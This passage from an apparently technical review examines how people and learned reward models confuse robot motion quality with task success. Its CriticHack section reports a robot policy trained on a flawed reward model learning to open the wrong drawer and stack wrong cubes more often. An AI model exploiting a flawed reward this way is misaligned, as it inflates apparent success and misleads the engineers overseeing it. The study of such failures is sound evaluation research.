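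In their abstract, Navasardyan and colleagues describe a systematic bias towards success, but their evidence for it is weak. They inspected a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and say that none of the claims from that analysis are statistically supported. Two of the other models had the opposite fault and answered "failure" to almost everything. There is better support for the benefit of cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. Part of the problem was therefore that the model had trouble finding or seeing the decisive evidence.

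*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained robots on such judgements. It comes closest of these experiments to testing failures that look purposeful. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes it opened the upper one instead. The researchers trained it to maximise its score from Robometer, a reward model that rates recordings of robots. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task.

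Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, and the latter increase is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect as Robometer.

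An engineer could easily miss this problem, because the robot's success rate rose and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This was mostly because many failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

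Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large changes from the original policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(score/β)

The average is over the attempts that end in that outcome, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts, so both wrong-drawer failures and successes became more common.

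The same formula shows how smooth failures could become more common. Suppose a policy produces 20% rough successes, 10% smooth failures and 70% rough failures, and β is 1. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 respectively, training raises successes to 60% and smooth failures to 11%. If the reward model has learned to reward success and smoothness equally, as in the example with hidden outcomes, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Successes then rise only to 36%, while smooth failures rise to 18%. Because successes increase in both cases, the success rate alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

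The researchers used the rule to make predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a similar one alone. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from one position, whichever of the two cubes was there. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated them when the right cube was there. The effect of this irrelevant detail thus depended on whether it coincided with success.

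The drawer result also held on a real robot arm. Policies trained on Robometer's scores failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% of 120 trials for policies trained on the simulator's record. The policy they all started from failed this way 8.3% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that Robometer rewards motion for looking purposeful, even though these failures did look purposeful. The robot had opened a drawer, and Robometer was poor at recognising which drawer the instruction meant. To fix this, the researchers put the other objects back where they had started, rendered the images again, and scored the new images. This removed nearly all the extra wrong-drawer failures in the simulation. It wouldn't remove a reward for smoothness, because it leaves the arm's motion unchanged.

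There is less evidence about smooth failures. *EVA* (2026) adds a smoothness reward to a system that generates videos of robot actions. Another program then works out commands for a real robot from those videos. Penalising abrupt commands led to more successful actions than only keeping the commands within the robot's limits. But the researchers acknowledge that a nearly motionless robot receives little penalty, and that a robot can move smoothly while interacting with an object in the wrong way.

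None of these studies tests whether a vision-language reward model scores a smooth failed attempt above a jerky one that completed as much of the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) uses a similar design for language, keeping the robot's movement the same and examining how reward models respond to changes in the instruction's wording.

The result of a similar test on motion would depend partly on how much of the motion a model's input frames capture. In the drawer experiment, Robometer received only eight frames from each attempt. For an eight-second attempt, that would be about one frame per second, so a brief twitch could fall between frames. Such a model might be unable to reward smoothness directly, but it could still reward an arm that appears in the right place at the right time.

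## When is motion quality a fair thing to judge, and how can it be separated from success?

People often have good reasons to care how a robot moves. If an arm carrying a full cup of coffee accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², the coffee's surface tilts to a slope of about 0.2, the acceleration divided by gravity. In a cup 8 cm wide, this raises the coffee 8 mm at one side, and an abrupt start makes it slosh higher. Repeated jolts also wear out gears, and a lurching arm can frighten the person next to it. Legible motion helped people making tea with a robot work out sooner which cup it was reaching for.

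A robot trained only to succeed may ignore the quality of its motion. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had a robot arm set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. Programs that learned only from success or failure put things in the right places, but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. A rater who marked such a robot down would have noticed something the success criterion left out.

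These are reasons to score motion openly, but they don't justify counting good motion as success. A restaurant owner might accept a few more failed deliveries in return for fewer broken plates, but can make that choice only if the two figures are reported separately. Engineers can also often measure the consequence of the motion instead of the motion itself. For example, they can decide beforehand that the robot succeeds if it delivers the cup and spills less than 5 ml, so that smoothness counts only as far as it keeps the coffee in the cup.

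Comfort and taste are harder to put into a criterion because they vary between people and jobs. The men and women in Hostettler's experiment tended to have opposite preferences about speed. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) notes that the task can determine whether it is better to have more or less of a quality such as speed. *TacStyle* (2026) treats style as a setting separate from the task, so that a user can ask for a gentler or more forceful version of the same job.

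### When smoothness is evidence of success

Another defence of judging by motion is that smooth robots succeed more often. This depends on cue validity. Suppose smooth attempts succeed 80% of the time and jerky ones 50%, and a rater compares one of each. If the outcomes are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
| Only the smooth attempt succeeds | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
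| Only the jerky attempt succeeds | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Both fail | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |

In half of the pairs, exactly one attempt succeeds, and in 80% of those it is the smooth one. A rater who can't see the outcome would therefore do well to choose the smooth attempt. But every mistake this rater makes denies credit to a jerky robot that succeeded where a smooth one failed. Choosing the smooth attempt also quickly becomes less accurate as the success rates converge. If jerky attempts succeeded 70% of the time, it would be right in only 63% of the pairs with one success.

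Now suppose engineers train the robot until every attempt is smooth. Raters can then no longer use smoothness to tell which attempts succeeded, and they may also misjudge the overall success rate. If half of the original attempts were smooth, 65% succeeded overall. Training that changed only the look of the motion would leave that rate at 65%, but a rater relying on the old rule would expect 80%.

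Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied a cue that stops predicting what a person prefers, though their cue was colour rather than motion. In their example, a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. A reward model can fit every choice using colour alone, and will then rank a small red box above a large blue one.

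Their remedy is to ask for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". The reward model represents each recording, reason and task as a list of numbers, and splits a recording's score into two parts:

score = part along the stated reason + everything else

Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice and limits how much the second can contribute. In the box example, a difference in size can then change the score a lot, while a difference in colour can change it only a little. When the link between colour and size changed, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

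The method might also stop a model from rewarding smoothness that only happened to accompany success, but it depends on people giving their real reasons. Someone swayed by smooth motion may sincerely write "it did the job better", much as the Michigan students were wrong about what had influenced them.

### Using motion as a warning

Designers can also make motion a better cue. Van den Brule and colleagues tested warning gestures in two experiments. Some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while others learned that they didn't. A robot that signals when it can't guarantee a good result gives people a chance to step in, and the researchers concluded that such warnings improve the interaction.

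Trembling that warns of failure tells a robot's partner when to watch it, even though the robot is no more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot fails in 18 of 60 rounds. If it trembles at random, a round with trembling has the same 30% chance of failure as any other. If it trembles before 15 of the failures and only 3 of the successes, the chance of failure is 83% in a round with trembling and 7% in a steady one.

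A warning like this works only if the robot can predict its own failures and its partner has had time to learn what the signal means. Someone who rates only a few clips of each robot may never learn this, and may just dislike the trembling. If engineers then train on those ratings, they could remove the warning without reducing the failures.

### Asking separate questions

The easiest way to separate success from motion quality is to ask evaluators a question about each. RoboArena evaluators already report progress and preference separately, and Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing rankings based on both.

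Torne and colleagues went further by letting people name the qualities they were comparing, such as speed, carefulness or completion. People compared 295 pairs of recordings of a task in which a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula, and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. One robot might use its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People can easily say which was cleaner and which kept hold of the toast, even if it is hard to say which did better overall.

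On four real tasks, robots trained on these separate judgements beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The results in simulation were more mixed. When a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, it succeeded 84% of the time with separate judgements and 79% with the same number of overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. Separate judgements had a clear advantage when the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, a task that combined a goal with a style. Throughput, which depends on both speed and success, was 1.19 with separate judgements and 0.73 with overall preferences.

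Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall preference, because people watched the videos once and then answered several questions. But with about five judgements per pair, each pair would take roughly two and a half times as long.

These results show that separate questions produce more useful labels for training, but not that people keep motion out of their answers about completion. Their answer to one question can still influence their answer to the next (a halo effect).

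Some recent evaluations still combine success and motion quality in one score. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), raters consider whether a robot followed its instruction and how well it moved, then give a single score from 1 to 5. Under the rating guidelines, once a robot meets the task's requirements, differences in score should mainly reflect execution. That priority is sensible, but someone who sees a 3 can't tell whether the robot succeeded clumsily or moved well and narrowly failed. *Eval-Actions* (2026) records success separately as yes or no, but the quality score of 1 to 10 given by its ten expert raters still covers success along with smoothness, collisions and efficiency.

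Separate headings don't guarantee that a machine judge will assess the right thing either. *R2S-Eval* prompts its vision-language model to describe motion smoothness and task success in different sections, and not to let an overall impression of success override a failed action. But it also instructs the model not to assume any goals beyond the actions the robot visibly attempts. A robot that moves the wrong cup without hesitation could therefore pass, because it completed the action it appeared to attempt.

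### Establishing the outcome without the motion

Raters could judge success from a picture of the final scene before they see the robot move, so that a graceful approach can't influence them. This would add a few seconds per attempt. It should reduce misreading, but none of these studies compares people who see only the final scene with people who watch the whole video. The closest evidence is that one vision-language model became slightly more accurate when images were cropped to the decisive area.

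A picture of the final scene can also mislead raters. They need more than one angle, or an illusion like the one with OpenAI's gripper could still fool them. From above, an object hanging from a gripper can look as if it is resting on the table. According to a language model's summary of evaluators' comments in RoboArena, one program sometimes failed to let go of an object after moving it to its destination. A final picture also won't show that the robot dropped two plates if both are intact.

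Automatic checks do not depend on a rater's impression. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, calculates success from the simulator's records, with partial credit for completed steps. It reports path length and smoothness separately. Its smoothness measure breaks the robot's speed curve into slow and fast oscillations, plots the strength of each, and measures the length of the resulting line. Jerky motion makes the line longer by adding bumps to it. Because the measure rescales the plot first, it depends less on the size and speed of a movement than the sum of squared jerks does.

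A simulator already records the position of every object. With a real robot, someone has to set up scales, contact sensors or carefully placed cameras for each task. Engineers could use a vision-language model instead, but the robot's motion can mislead that too. Jangir and colleagues describe a control program called Octo that slowly lowered the robot's arm straight onto the workbench. Their automatic scorer rated Octo above programs that moved the arm much more while trying and failing to do the task.

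*Robometer* (2026), the reward model from the drawer experiment, has a separate output for success. Adding failed attempts to its training data made it better at telling failures from successes, but it could still barely distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one.

An automatic check can also be accurate but too narrow. The programs that dropped plates had learned from a signal that recorded where the plates ended up. A stricter check could have included each plate's speed when it touched the table, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

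### Comparing like with like

If both robots succeed, a preference between them can't reflect a difference in success. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* compared robots in this way. People preferred movements taken from videos of human hands 70% of the time, or 80% if ties are left out. The 70% figure is the better guide to how often people cared about the difference.

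*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* also graded motion only among successes. Two engineers sorted successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, using criteria fixed beforehand for each task. For picking up an object, the highest grade required a direct, confident movement without hesitating or dropping the object. These criteria still mix appearance with consequences, because hesitation may delay the task by only a second, while dropping an object may break it.

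A program can apply the same rule. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies* calculates speed and smoothness only up to the point where the robot completes the task, and sets its grade boundaries from successful attempts. With four grades, for example, the smoothest quarter of successes would get the top grade. A frozen arm can't score well for smoothness, because it never completes the task. But the grades are relative, so a movement that earns the top grade now may earn a lower one after the robot improves.

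Matching quickly reduces the number of usable pairs. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, only 45 contain two successes, and 900 contain one success and one failure. If researchers also sort the attempts into five equal bands of smoothness and keep only pairs from the same band, they will lose about four-fifths of the pairs in both groups.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) required pairs of one successful and one failed attempt from SOAR, a collection of real robot attempts. Many tasks had too few attempts or far more failures than successes, and only three had enough pairs.

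Two successful attempts may also differ in precision. *Shades of Success* (2026) measures how closely a robot's handling of objects follows a set of demonstrations. This score agreed best with human ratings on tasks that required precise placement, whereas jerk agreed best on closing a drawer, where people were judging smoothness. In a placement task, a preference between two successful attempts may therefore reflect how well each robot placed the object rather than how it moved. Researchers should match attempts on precision as well as success before they attribute any remaining preference to motion.

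To find out whether people notice failure, researchers also need pairs with the same motion but different outcomes, and some in which the smoother robot failed.

### Fitting success and style together

Instead of discarding unmatched pairs, researchers can estimate both effects at once. Leaving speed aside, the model from the discussion of recordings becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aΔS + bΔM)))

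ΔS is the difference in success, as before, and ΔM is now simply 1 if A was clearly smoother, −1 if B was, and 0 if they were alike. Different pairs provide different information about the weights:

| Pair | What it measures | A's chance if a = 2 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally smooth, only A succeeded | a | 88% |
| Same outcome, A smoother | b | 73% |
| A smoother, only A succeeded | a + b | 95% |
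| A smoother, only B succeeded | b − a | 27% |

If every smooth attempt in a collection succeeds and every jerky one fails, only the third kind of pair shows a difference. The fitted total is then 3, but it could come from people who care only about success, only about smoothness, or about both. More labels of that kind would not show which. The fourth kind of pair is the most useful check. If people choose the smooth failure 45% of the time instead of 27%, the two effects don't simply add up, and one possible reason is that smooth motion makes the failure harder to notice.

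The weight b still can't separate misreading from valuing motion. For that, researchers can ask of each attempt whether it succeeded, and fit

log-odds of answering "yes" = h + dS + eM

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, M is 1 for smooth motion and 0 for jerky, and h sets how often people call a jerky failure a success. If h is −2 and e is 1, people call 12% of jerky failures and 27% of smooth failures successes. A positive e is evidence of misreading when the outcome is in plain view, but reflects an inference from motion when the outcome is hidden. Researchers could then estimate b again from pairs in which the rater got both outcomes right, which would come closer to how much people value smoothness itself.

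Chatbot rankings already make a similar separation. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena, the public ranking that inspired RoboArena, has offered a version that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, and some models changed places noticeably. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model for chatbots designed to ignore length and style. But there is less reason to ignore style in robots, because a jerky arm can be dangerous, while a longer answer is rarely dangerous in itself.

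Keeping the terms separate also helps in training. In a small simulated experiment, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) used examples to model a person's preference for an arm to move anticlockwise, then added this preference to a known reward for reaching the target. The arm had been taking the most efficient route, which was clockwise. Adding the preference made it go anticlockwise and earn less task reward. The engineer could see how much task reward was lost by moving in the preferred style, which would have been impossible if a single learned score had covered both.

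Torne and colleagues' program takes a separate target for each quality instead of using fixed weights, and a user can change the targets without retraining it. It could place a nut on either the left or the right peg, and it learned to use the right peg quickly even though all its original examples of that were slow. When the researchers averaged the same scores into one, success at putting objects into containers fell from 84% to 18%. They also changed the training method in that comparison, so averaging may not explain the whole drop.

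Subtracting the style term from a ranking can favour programs that break more plates. If smoother programs also break fewer plates, and nobody recorded the breakages, then b includes some of the raters' concern for the plates, and subtracting the style term removes that concern from the ranking. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording breakages as a separate term and by publishing the uncorrected ranking next to the corrected one.
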